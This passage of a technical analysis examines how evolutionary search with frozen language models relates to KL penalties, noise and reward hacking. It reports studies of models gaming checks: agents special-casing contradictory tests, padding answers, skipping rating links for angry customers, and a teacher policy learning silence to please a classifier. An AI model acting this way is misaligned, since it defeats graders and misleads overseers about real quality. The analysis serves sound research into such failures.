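The other feature is the predictor's uncertainty, which a typical checker for code or mathematics lacks. Such a checker is deterministic, so $P(S_t\mid x)$ is either 0 or 1. Multiplying by it repeatedly has the same effect as multiplying once, so with exact fitting CbAS and DbAS would both arrive at the prior restricted to candidates that meet the target. The ratio can still correct for drift and poor fits, but a high enough target overrides the prior with or without it. In the four-output example, a target score of 5 leaves only the garbled string.

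### How much redrawing would stop an exploit?

Evolutionary loops with language models generally don't compute a ratio like this. If a frozen model pulls the search back toward its prior, it does so by sometimes replacing what is in the parents with what it would have written without them. A simple calculation shows how often this would have to happen.

Suppose an exploit has probability 1% under the prior and selection triples its odds in each generation. The odds go from 1:99 to 243:99 in five generations, which is a probability of 71%. Now suppose that after each round of selection, a share $r$ of the population is replaced with fresh draws from the prior. If the exploit's share is $p_t$, then

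$$p_{t+1}=(1-r)\,\frac{3p_t}{1+2p_t}+0.01\,r.$$

The fraction is the exploit's share after selection, and the last term is what the fresh draws contribute. Setting $p_{t+1}=p_t$ gives a quadratic equation for the level where the exploit settles. The table also gives that level for an exploit with a prior probability of one in a million.

| Share redrawn, $r$ | Exploit starts at 1% | Exploit starts at one in a million |
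|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 25% |
| 2/3 | 6% | 0.06% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 0.0007% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 0.00013% |

While the exploit is rare, each generation multiplies its share by about $3(1-r)$. This factor is above 1 when $r<2/3$, so the exploit spreads until it is common, and its rarity only delays this. With $r=0.3$, the one-in-a-million exploit reaches 48% after 20 generations. When $r>2/3$, the factor is below 1 and only the fresh draws keep the exploit present. The change at $r=2/3$ is sharper for the rarer exploit.

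Redrawing guarantees that every output keeps at least $r$ times its prior probability, so ordinary text never disappears. This limits $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the divergence of the prior from the population, to $\log(1/r)$, or 1.2 nats at $r=0.3$. The usual KL penalty instead restrains the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Under redrawing, that divergence settles at 6.9 nats for the one-in-a-million exploit, and it would be larger for a rarer one.

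The threshold also rises quickly as selection gets stronger. If selection multiplies a rare exploit's share by $s$, redrawing a fraction $r$ of the population suppresses the exploit only when $r>1-1/s$. A search that keeps its top tenth can multiply the share by ten, so it would need to redraw more than 90% of its population.

Population genetics has a similar limit, called the error threshold. The fittest genotype persists only if its reproductive advantage, multiplied by the chance of copying it without error, exceeds 1. With a threefold advantage and a genome of 100 letters, selection can maintain it only if the error rate per letter is below about 1.1%. Biologists usually worry about losing the fittest genotype, but here it corresponds to an exploit that we want to lose. However, if an exploit and a legitimate breakthrough are both rare under the prior and have the same selective advantage,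 a redraw rate high enough to suppress one also suppresses the other.

John Kingman's house-of-cards model extends the comparison to a continuous range of fitness. In lecture notes on the model, Henard describes mutation as resampling from a fixed distribution, as in the redraw example. The population settles into a skewed version of that distribution if mutation is strong enough. If selection is strong enough, a positive share of the population gathers at the maximum fitness, even though no such share exists there in the initial population or among the mutants.

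The threshold can also be expressed for language model crossover. Suppose the model's prior has the weight of $c$ extra parents alongside the $k$ real ones in the prompt, as in the formula with imaginary survivors. The share redrawn is then $c/(k+c)$, which exceeds 2/3 only if $c>2k$. With four parents in the prompt, the prior would have to count for more than eight parents. This assumes that the model averages its prior and the parents in a simple way, which real models may not do.

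The chains of program edits suggest that the pull is sometimes far too weak. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for a small mutation, the chains hardly ever reached a new program skeleton. An exploit that depended on the skeleton would almost always survive such an edit, so the effective $r$ for that feature would be close to zero. More exploratory instructions changed the skeleton much more often, but a changed skeleton is not necessarily what the model would write from scratch.

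In a keep-if-better search such as the circle-packing loop, a program with an exploit that outscored every program without one would remain the parent. Even if the model removed the exploit from every child, the loop would discard those children because they scored lower.

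## Does a frozen model plus selection amount to a KL penalty?

A frozen model plus selection can amount to a KL penalty, but only under narrow conditions. If edits are reversible and every comparison carries fresh noise of a particular shape, a loop that keeps the better-scoring version settles on exactly the distribution that a KL penalty would produce. Li proves this for loops that score the parent and the child afresh at each comparison, as GEPA, a method for evolving instructions, does when it tries a new instruction on a small batch of tasks. Unlike the usual penalty, the resulting one measures distance from the mutation equilibrium (the distribution that edits would reach without selection) instead of the starting model, and its strength depends on how noisy the score is.

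### Why a noisy loop settles on a tilt

Let $f(y)$ be the score that program $y$ would average over unlimited measurements. The loop edits a parent $y$ into a child $y'$ with probability $K(y'\mid y)$, measures both programs with fresh noise, and keeps $y'$ if it scores higher. Noise sometimes makes a worse child score higher than its parent, which limits how high an $f$ the search can reach.

Suppose the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. The child then wins with probability

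$$a(y,y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[f(y')-f(y)]}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means less noise. Dividing this by $a(y',y)$, the chance of the reverse replacement, gives $e^{\beta[f(y')-f(y)]}$. Hence

$$e^{\beta f(y)}\,a(y,y')=e^{\beta f(y')}\,a(y',y).$$

Reversibility means that, at the mutation equilibrium $\pi$, edits from $y$ to $y'$ are as frequent as edits back:

$$\pi(y)\,K(y'\mid y)=\pi(y')\,K(y\mid y').$$

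Multiply the two equations and divide by the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi_\beta(y)\,K(y'\mid y)\,a(y,y')=\pi_\beta(y')\,K(y\mid y')\,a(y',y),\qquad \pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)}}{Z}.$$

The left side is how often a search distributed as $\pi_\beta$ moves from $y$ to $y'$, and the right side is how often it moves back. The two are equal for every pair of programs, so another round leaves $\pi_\beta$ unchanged. The distribution $\pi_\beta$ is the tilt of $\pi$, and it maximizes the penalized objective with $\pi$ in place of the starting model.

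The proof shows that a search already at the tilt stays there. For a search to reach the tilt from any starting program, some sequence of edits must also be able to turn any program into any other. Otherwise, the search stays within the group of programs where it began, which may not include the best ones.

Reversibility can fail even when the mutation equilibrium is uniform. Suppose a model edits program A into B, B into C and C into A 90% of the time, and makes the reverse edits 10% of the time. Without selection, each program has a third of the probability. If C scores 1 and the others score 0, with $\beta=2$, the tilt would give C 79% and the other two 11% each. The actual search gives C 75%, A 16% and B 9%, so A is more common than B even though they have the same score and the same share at the mutation equilibrium. The error is small here, but it isn't guaranteed to stay small in a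 larger system.

There is some evidence that simple edits are nearly reversible. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) examines tasks in which a model reads one word and generates another. If the transitions are reversible, one can assign each word a number, its potential, so that the changes in potential implied by the transition rates add up to zero around any closed path. The transitions nearly met this condition. But generating a word is far simpler than editing a program.

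### Distance from the mutation equilibrium

The earlier example with loops and recursion shows how much the reference matters. The model writes recursive solutions 30% of the time from scratch, but their share falls to 4.8% under repeated editing. Suppose recursion scores one point more and $\beta=2$. With a KL penalty toward the starting model, recursion would settle at 76%. With the keep-if-better loop, it would settle at 27%, because the tilt starts from 4.8% rather than 30%.

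In this case the process ends up close to the starting model, but only because selection happens to cancel the drift. If loops scored higher instead, selection and drift would push in the same direction, and recursion would fall below 1%.

For any distribution $q$, the two distances are related by

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right],$$

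where $p$ is the starting model. The loop therefore penalizes an output less if repeated editing produces it more often than writing from scratch does. If an exploit is 1,000 times more common at the mutation equilibrium than under the starting model, the discount is 6.9 nats. An operator that tends to edit exploits away would make them more costly instead. Since the instruction in the prompt affects the mutation equilibrium, rewording it changes what the penalty protects.

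Best-of-n sampling with a noisy score can penalize distance from the starting model itself, because it draws fresh samples instead of editing earlier ones. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed distribution in which the difference between two independent draws is logistic), the distribution of the returned output approaches the tilt of the starting model as the number of draws grows. Li compared best-of-n sampling with an editing loop in a simulation where fresh samples had an average quality of 0 and editing without selection drifted to an average of 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the editing loop reached 1.51, against a predicted 1.50. In theory, independent sampling levels off at 1.

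### The noise sets the strength

Real measurement noise is rarely logistic, but Li shows that the noise's shape matters little when each edit changes quality only slightly. For a small quality difference $\Delta$, the logistic rule accepts the child with probability about $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta}{4}\Delta$. Any other symmetric noise gives about $\tfrac12+d\,\Delta$, where $d$ is the probability density of the noise difference at zero. The two probabilities agree if $\beta=4d$.

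If each measurement has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two measurements has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ and density $1/(2\sqrt\pi\,\sigma)$ at zero. Therefore

$$\beta=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

Suppose quality at the mutation equilibrium follows a standard normal distribution. Tilting this distribution raises its mean by $\beta$, leaves its variance unchanged, and gives a KL divergence of $\beta^2/2$ from the mutation equilibrium.

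| Noise per measurement, $\sigma$ | $\beta$ (also the gain in average quality) | KL from the mutation equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.64 nats |
| 0.5 | 2.26 | 2.5 nats |
| 0.25 | 4.51 | 10.2 nats |
| 0.1 | 11.3 | 64 nats |

Halving the noise doubles $\beta$ and quadruples the divergence. In simulations with larger edits and little noise, the gain was somewhat larger than this formula predicts. With $\sigma=1/3$ and edits that kept half of the parent's deviation from the average, it was 4.0 instead of the predicted 3.4.

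The noise therefore acts like the adjustable weight on an explicit penalty, and a developer can change the noise unintentionally. When parent and child share a fresh batch of $m$ tasks, $\beta$ grows roughly with $\sqrt m$. Going from one task to 64 multiplies $\beta$ by about eight, or by more if the tasks come from a small fixed pool. A developer who adds these tasks to make the score more reliable also removes most of the penalty.

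Taking more measurements doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. An exploit that gets past the checker every time has a high average score, so it has a high $f$ in the tilt. Noise limits how strongly the search favors the exploit but doesn't help distinguish it from a legitimate program with the same average.

### Do real searches reach the predicted level?

Li tested the tilt on searches for programs that pack items into bins as the items arrive one at a time. A program's quality is the lowest number of bins that the items' total volume would allow, divided by the number it uses, averaged over 200 fixed problem instances. The searches started from first fit, a simple rule with quality 0.943. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the mutations, given either a neutral instruction, a request for one small change, or a request for a substantially different heuristic.

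For each combination, Li first ran 24 chains without selection for 100 steps and used their second halves to estimate the mutation equilibrium. Li used this sample to calculate the tilt's average quality at four batch sizes, from 1 to 64 instances, and recorded these predictions before starting the search. Each search ran for 150 steps with six random seeds. With Haiku, the neutral instruction and batches of 16, for example, unselected programs averaged about 0.944. The prediction was 0.9541 and the search reached 0.9533, achieving 92% of the predicted gain.

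The effective sample sizes that Li reports roughly indicate the penalty's strength in this setting. Reweighting the 1,224 sampled programs by the tilt gives an effective sample size of about 480 with one-instance batches and about 10 with batches of 64. The predicted tilt is then at most about $\log(1224/480)=0.9$ nats from the mutation equilibrium with one-instance batches and 4.8 nats with batches of 64, although the second figure depends on very few programs.

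Larger batches led to better programs in six of the seven settings studied, which include one on another task. Any theory of selection under noise would predict that. The predicted levels were wrong, and whether they were too high or too low depended on how much children inherited from their parents.

| Setting | Correlation between parent's and child's quality | Share of predicted gain reached |
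|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, rewrite | −0.01 | 119% |
| Haiku, rewrite | 0.13 | 109% |
| Haiku, neutral | 0.61 | 88% |
| Sonnet, neutral | 0.84 | 80% |
| Sonnet, small change | 0.88 | 62% |
| Haiku, small change | 0.91 | 73% |

Searches that edited the parent behaved as if the penalty were stronger than the noise implied. With batches of up to 16, $\beta$ would have to be between 25% and about 70% of the calculated value to match their results. But a search that hasn't had time to settle would also fall short, so this isn't evidence of a stronger lasting penalty.

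Li therefore started more searches from a program of quality 0.9559, above every prediction. If slow convergence were the whole explanation, these runs should have fallen to the predicted level and stayed there. With small changes, they were 0.0024 to 0.0043 below it after 300 steps in all four cases tested.

That starting program had itself come from a search, which raised the possibility that search-selected programs are fragile in some way. Li took twelve programs with quality close to 0.9544, six found by searches and six visited by chains without selection, and ran Sonnet's small changes from each for 300 steps. The runs from unselected programs ended at an average of 0.9535, exactly as predicted, while those from search-selected programs ended at 0.9525. So the results still depended on where the runs started, but the origin of the programs was not randomized and the difference is not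 robust.

Li later found flaws in two of the registered analyses. One treated searches with different batch sizes as independent even though they shared proposals. The other gave too much weight to parents that were hard to improve, because a search keeps drawing children from such a parent until one is accepted. Corrections and later checks weakened several verdicts:

| Hypothesis | Registered verdict | After further checks |
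|---|---|---|
| Rewrites reach the prediction and small changes fall short | Passed | Still passes |
| A line fitted to four settings predicts the share reached in two new ones | Passed in both | Fails for small changes |
| With small changes, search-selected parents are harder to improve than unselected ones of equal quality | Passed | Narrowly misses the required margin |
| Origin still matters after 300 steps | Passed narrowly | p = 0.053; the pass survives leaving out a single start in only 4 of 12 cases |

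Results on a travelling-salesman task were inconclusive. They agreed with the predictions but varied a great deal between seeds, and with batches of 16 or 64 the predictions depended on only one or two programs. The task does show that a pull toward the mutation equilibrium can lead to worse programs. The starting rule, which always visits the nearest remaining city, had quality 1, while programs edited without selection averaged 0.852. With batches of up to 16, the best of 300 independent edits of the starting rule did better than the loop.

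The pattern from bin packing did not carry over to prompts. Haiku wrote instructions for counting letters in lists of words and also followed them, so the policy was editing its own prompt. With batches of four questions, the tilt predicted 47% accuracy for small changes, and the search reached 76%. For bolder changes, the prediction was 67% and the search reached 78%. The search with small changes, which had the higher parent–child correlation, exceeded its prediction by more.

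A likely reason is that the chains used for calibration had not settled. Under repeated small changes, accuracy fell from 61% in the first ten steps to 41% by step 40. The prediction was made by reweighting part of the sample, and the best prompt in that part had 73% accuracy, so the predicted average could not exceed 73%. Li also scored each prompt on the full set of questions only once, so some of the apparent gain may be luck.

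It is therefore still unclear whether the tilt describes where language model edits eventually settle. Searches from different starting programs had not reached a common level within 300 steps. They might converge later, the edits might be irreversible, or the searches might have missed rare good programs that belong to the mutation equilibrium. In a search of practical length, the starting program can affect the result as much as the penalty does.

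### Stored scores reward lucky noise

The proof requires fresh noise at every comparison, but many systems, like the circle-packing loop, never re-measure the parent. Every child then has to beat a stored score that lucky noise may have inflated, and that score can only rise. If the noise has no upper limit, the combination of program and stored score has no stationary distribution, so the search has no fixed $\beta$.

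In a simulation by Li where the noise was as large as the spread in quality among fresh samples, storing scores removed the lasting penalty. The stored score exceeded true quality by 2.0 after 32 evaluations and by 3.6 after 8,192, but true quality kept rising. After 8,192 evaluations it was 3.52, compared with 1.14 for the loop with re-scoring, which had levelled off near its tilt.

In an exploratory run on bin packing, by contrast, the search with stored scores did no better within 400 evaluations than the one with re-scoring. With one-instance batches, its final score was too high by 0.015, about three times the difference in true quality between the smallest and largest batches. Its stored scores had become so hard to beat that it accepted almost nothing in the second half of the run. A search can therefore stay near its start because of a lucky measurement, regardless of what the model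 tends to generate.

Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Suppose a child is worse than its parent by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. It wins 16% of the time, and in those comparisons it appears, on average, half a standard deviation better than its parent.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages and solving arithmetic problems. In each of 20 generations, the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. After the first rewrite, most proposals made the instruction worse. In a preregistered study, the final instruction's score on the selection items exceeded its accuracy on 600 unseen items by 13 to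 20 points when the loop selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256.

If the loop draws 16 items at random and keeps reusing them, its score is effectively exact for those items. The search then optimizes a slightly wrong score without the random reversals that create the penalty. When a Qwen3.5-4B model started from an already competent instruction, the score in 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on the bank messages, while accuracy on unseen items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

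GEPA also reuses its validation set, even though it first tries each instruction on a small batch. With 16 validation items, its reported gain on question classification was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2 points.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not help over whole runs. Drawing new items in every generation did not raise the final gain either, though Hu and Tang tried this in only one setting, with only three seeds. Scoring the first instruction and a late one on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias from the measured progress, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. This check detects apparent gains due to noise, but it would miss an exploit that works on any item.

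### Exact scores and the order of discovery

As the noise falls to zero, $\beta$ grows without limit and the penalty disappears. A search that accepts only strict improvements on an exact score never moves to a lower-scoring program. Its acceptance rule doesn't favor ordinary programs over strange ones, so the operator can restrain the search only by failing to propose a program or by taking a long time to propose it.

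A search that accepts only improvements stops when no available edit improves the program, even if a much better program is two edits away. A noisy loop could accept the worse program in between. The edit instruction also affects this limit, since the model almost never changed a program's structure in some of the chains that Gurkan and colleagues ran without selection.

An edit's surprisal given the parent limits how quickly the search can find it. An edit with a surprisal of $s$ nats takes about $e^s$ children to find on average. At 10 nats that is about 22,000 children, which a large search can generate, and at 20 nats it is 485 million. In the loop and recursion example, the search would find recursion after about 100 edits and never leave it.

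Models differ in how often they find improvements. In Zhang and colleagues' study of fifteen models, the share of generations that beat the best score so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the models' ability to solve the tasks without search. DeepSeek-V3 did best in the first generation but did not make the largest gains afterwards.

Population genetics describes when such differences decide the outcome. If new variants are rare, the first beneficial one can spread through the whole population before another appears. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* explains that mutation bias, the tendency of some mutations to occur more often than others, can then strongly influence adaptation. If many variants arise together, they compete and the fittest usually wins.

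*Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes simulations in which Cano and colleagues varied the mutation supply, which is the population size times the mutation rate. At a supply of about 0.0001, the mix of mutations that spread was almost proportional to the mix that occurred. As the supply grew, the influence of the bias shrank, mostly between 0.01 and 1, and eventually vanished. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* adds that bias can still affect which path evolution takes when the supply is fairly high.

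The same reasoning applies to the number of children per round. Suppose a model makes a modest improvement in 2% of its edits and a much larger one in 0.1%. If the loop draws one child at a time, the modest improvement comes first 95% of the time. With 512 children, the larger one appears in the first round 40% of the time, and the loop selects it whenever it appears. With 4,000 children, this rises to 98%. As the number of children grows, the search's first step depends less on how often the model proposes each edit and more on how the edits score. The first step matters most if it rules out the alternative, as when the modest improvement commits the program to a different algorithm.

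Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) note in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* that beneficial mutations run out fastest in the class that the existing bias favors. Theory predicts that reversing the bias then gives access to more of them. By analogy, a search that has used up the improvements one instruction readily produces may gain from a different instruction, which would also move the search away from the kinds of changes the first one tends to produce.

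### Choosing the tilt instead of inheriting it

A developer who wants a definite penalty can build it into the acceptance rule. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *SMCEVOLVE*, target the tilt of the starting model and choose $\beta$ themselves. SMCEvolve draws a population of programs from the starting model and raises $\beta$ in stages from zero. At each stage, it resamples the parents with probabilities that depend exponentially on their scores, and the model edits them. It always accepts a child that scores higher than its parent, and accepts one that scores lower by $\delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\delta}$.

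This introduces randomness deliberately, so a penalty can survive even if the score is exact. For the starting model to be the reference, however, the rule also has to correct for what the operator tends to propose. The exact version, known as Metropolis–Hastings, multiplies $e^{\beta[f(y')-f(y)]}$ by

$$\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\cdot\frac{K(y\mid y')}{K(y'\mid y)}$$

before deciding. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so SMCEvolve sets the whole expression to 1.

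That omission brings back the mutation equilibrium. Under the simplified rule, the chance of accepting an edit divided by the chance of accepting its reverse is still $e^{\beta[f(y')-f(y)]}$, the only property of the acceptance step that Li's proof uses. If the edits are reversible, repeating the rule at a fixed $\beta$ leads to the tilt of the mutation equilibrium, even though the population began as samples from the starting model. The omitted expression would have pulled the search back toward the starting model. Deng and colleagues leave out the same factor when they mutate practice problems, and they say it cancels only if the edits are reversible with respect to the base distribution.

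Jiang and colleagues argue that the factor is close to 1 for small local edits. But small errors can accumulate, and if the factor were 1.1 for each of 100 successive edits, the product would be almost 14,000. They also cite their rule's high acceptance rate. The rule uses only scores, so that rate would be the same whatever the missing factor was.

SMCEvolve finds good programs. In one task, packing 21 circles into a rectangle, its best of three runs scored 0.9993, where 1 matches AlphaEvolve's result, while the best of the three competing systems scored 0.9514. Changing selection gradually seems to help, since the score fell to 0.9514 when Jiang and colleagues chose parents at random and to 0.9760 when they always chose the best. But these results don't test whether the programs follow the intended distribution, and reporting the best program found adds a round of selection that the penalty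 doesn't cover.

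## Does staying close to the pretrained model prevent reward hacking?

As the four-output example showed, a search that stays within a few nats of the starting model can still settle on an exploit that the model already produces fairly often. How well staying close prevents reward hacking therefore depends on how likely the starting model is to produce real exploits, and that likelihood varies enormously.

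### Likely and unlikely exploits

The relevant probability is that of all the outputs that use an exploit, taken together. Call this set $C$ and its probability under the starting model $p(C)$. The cheapest way to use the exploit every time is to keep the model's own distribution within $C$ and drop everything else, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{1}{p(C)}.$$

A particular 500-token program may have a surprisal of 80 nats. But if 5% of the model's programs contain some version of a trick, a search that always uses the trick can be only 3 nats from the model.

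To produce garbled text that fools a learned scorer, a policy has to move far from its starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran a token-by-token search for strings that score highly under Starling 7B-alpha, a model trained to rate the quality of answers. The best string had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats under Llama 2-chat, or 10 nats per token. A policy that produced it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the average score by only 0.026. At the same divergence, a policy could instead sample only from the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs, so a pull toward Llama effectively rules out the garbled string.

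Special-casing a test requires much less divergence from the starting model. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so any solution that passes must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks built from bugs in real software projects, with one expected test value altered. If that were its rate on every task, a policy that always cheated would need a KL divergence of 0.27 nats from GPT-5.

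A model can also pad its answers without writing unusual text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers to medical questions have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. Deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers GPT-5.5's score on one such test from 57.2 to 51.8. This adjustment corrects the score without changing the model.

Flattery is just as ordinary, and some exploits are omissions. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told models acting as customer-service agents to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. A model can improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers, and nothing in those conversations would have high surprisal.

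### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL limit can fail against exploits the model is very unlikely to produce, if those exploits score highly enough. They write the measured score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The proof depends on the error being heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

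To see how the proof works, pick a very high score $t$, and let $\bar F(t)$ be the chance that the starting model exceeds it. Now raise that chance to $c/t$ and rescale the other probabilities to fit. These outputs add at least about $c$ to the average score, at a cost of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$. The KL divergence therefore falls to zero as $t$ increases, while the gain stays at $c$, which can be arbitrarily large.

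Suppose an output from the pretrained model scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. With $t = 10^6$ and $c = 10$, the policy raises this probability from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$. The average score rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence from the pretrained model is 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

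The new policy behaves like the starting model in all but one of every 100,000 outputs. Unless true value is also heavy-tailed, its average hardly changes, so the measured score can grow without limit while the outputs get no better. The constant $Z$ in the tilt is infinite for every positive $\beta$, so the penalized objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist. A search might never find one, and best-of-n wouldn't in this example, because it can make an output at most $n$ times likelier and this policy requires a factor of $10^{13}$. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to end with both a high score and a large divergence. The theorem also doesn't apply to a score with a maximum, but such a score can still be hacked, as in the four-output example, where the highest score was 5.

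Heavy-tailed error also causes problems when a search keeps every answer that scores above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues assume that the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Under these assumptions, the average true value of the answers the search keeps falls back to the starting model's average as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error and is very weak evidence of quality.

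Light tails give a much better result. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, then

$$p(v)\,p(x)\,e^{\beta(v+x)}=\big[p(v)\,e^{\beta v}\big]\big[p(x)\,e^{\beta x}\big],$$

so the tilt acts on each separately. With normal distributions, it raises average true value by $\beta\sigma_V^2$ and average error by $\beta\sigma_X^2$. If the two variances are equal, half of the measured improvement is real, and this remains so at every strength of selection. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if both parts are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

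They then checked the tails of two open scorers. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama were roughly normally distributed, as were the other scorer's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Learned scorers may therefore be light-tailed in practice, although sampling gives little evidence about the far tail.

The remaining assumption, that errors are independent of true value, probably fails. Suppose true value is normal with standard deviation 1, and the scorer makes errors only on middling answers, those with true values between −1 and 1. If those errors are normal with standard deviation 2, nearly all of the very highest scores belong to middling answers. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected answers settles at no more than 1, even though far better answers exist. This happens even though the errors have light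 tails and average zero for every kind of answer.

### What an imitator can't rule out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection that applies even when the score has a maximum. A pretrained model imitates the people who wrote its training data, but a policy can stay close to the model and still be far from those people. Suppose the people never take some action, but the model gives it a 1% chance because the training data can't rule it out. The people are then only 0.01 nats from the model. A policy that copies the model exactly is zero nats from the model but infinitely far from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

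Cohen and colleagues study an idealized Bayesian imitator. It gives every computable rule of behaviour an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, and updates these weights using the observed actions of trusted people. For any rule that fits those actions, there is another that follows it exactly until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.

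Let $\Delta$ be the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a procedure for finding high-reward actions. The two rules make identical predictions until the event occurs, so data from before the event can't favor either one. The imitator must therefore still give reward-seeking a weight of about $2^{-\Delta}$ when the event occurs. A policy that seeks reward from then on is at most about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats from the imitator.

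If the switch takes 100 bits to describe, the total KL divergence from the imitator is 69 nats, whether the policy then takes a hundred actions or a billion. The total doesn't keep growing because, after the switch, the imitator comes to assign high probability to the same behavior continuing. More training data helps only as the simple events that have never happened run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens more slowly than any computable function grows to infinity.

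No real model is such an imitator, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model. They trained a copy of it to play the teacher in a conversation with a student. The reward was higher when a sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. The policy's design limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then did the same. The classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the pretrained model's conversations in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy.

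Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. In longer conversations, silences were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. A small per-token divergence can therefore be misleading.

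The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that happened to get high reward, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximizes reward. But the penalty may well be one-off in self-variation too. A search that pastes its best program into the prompt gives the model a pattern to continue, so a trick that was improbable given only the task may be likely once the parent program contains it.

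Replacing KL divergence with another distance can make reward hacking worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, so moving 1% of the probability to an unheard-of action counts the same as moving it to a common one. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only the reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person and not an imitation.

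Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the pretrained model with a pessimistic imitator as the reference. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute this at scale. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where mistakes could be catastrophic.

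### Selection can lower quality without any retraining

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large learned scorer as a stand-in for true quality, trained smaller scorers to imitate it, and optimized against the smaller ones with best-of-n and reinforcement learning. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, true quality rose and then fell as optimization increased, following a roughly quadratic curve.

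For best-of-n, where every candidate is an ordinary sample from an unchanged model, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in true quality with

$$d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d=a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

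In 2024, Pan, He and colleagues found a similar split without a trained scorer, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. A language model repeatedly revised essays in response to feedback and scores from the same model acting as a judge. The judge's scores drifted away from human ratings, although the model wrote every revision and its weights never changed. When the same model writes and judges, staying close to its typical output may offer no protection against reward hacking, because the judge could overrate that kind of text.

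Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attribute the shape of these curves to the winner's curse, which gets worse as the number of candidates $n$ grows. They prove that, under mild conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as $n$ increases or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best $n$, which they call the hacking threshold.

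A small example shows where the threshold falls. Rank the model's outputs by measured score from 0 to 1, and suppose the true value equals the rank, except that the top 1% are exploits worth nothing. The average true value of best-of-n is then

$$\int_0^{0.99}u\cdot n\,u^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}\,(0.99)^{n+1}.$$

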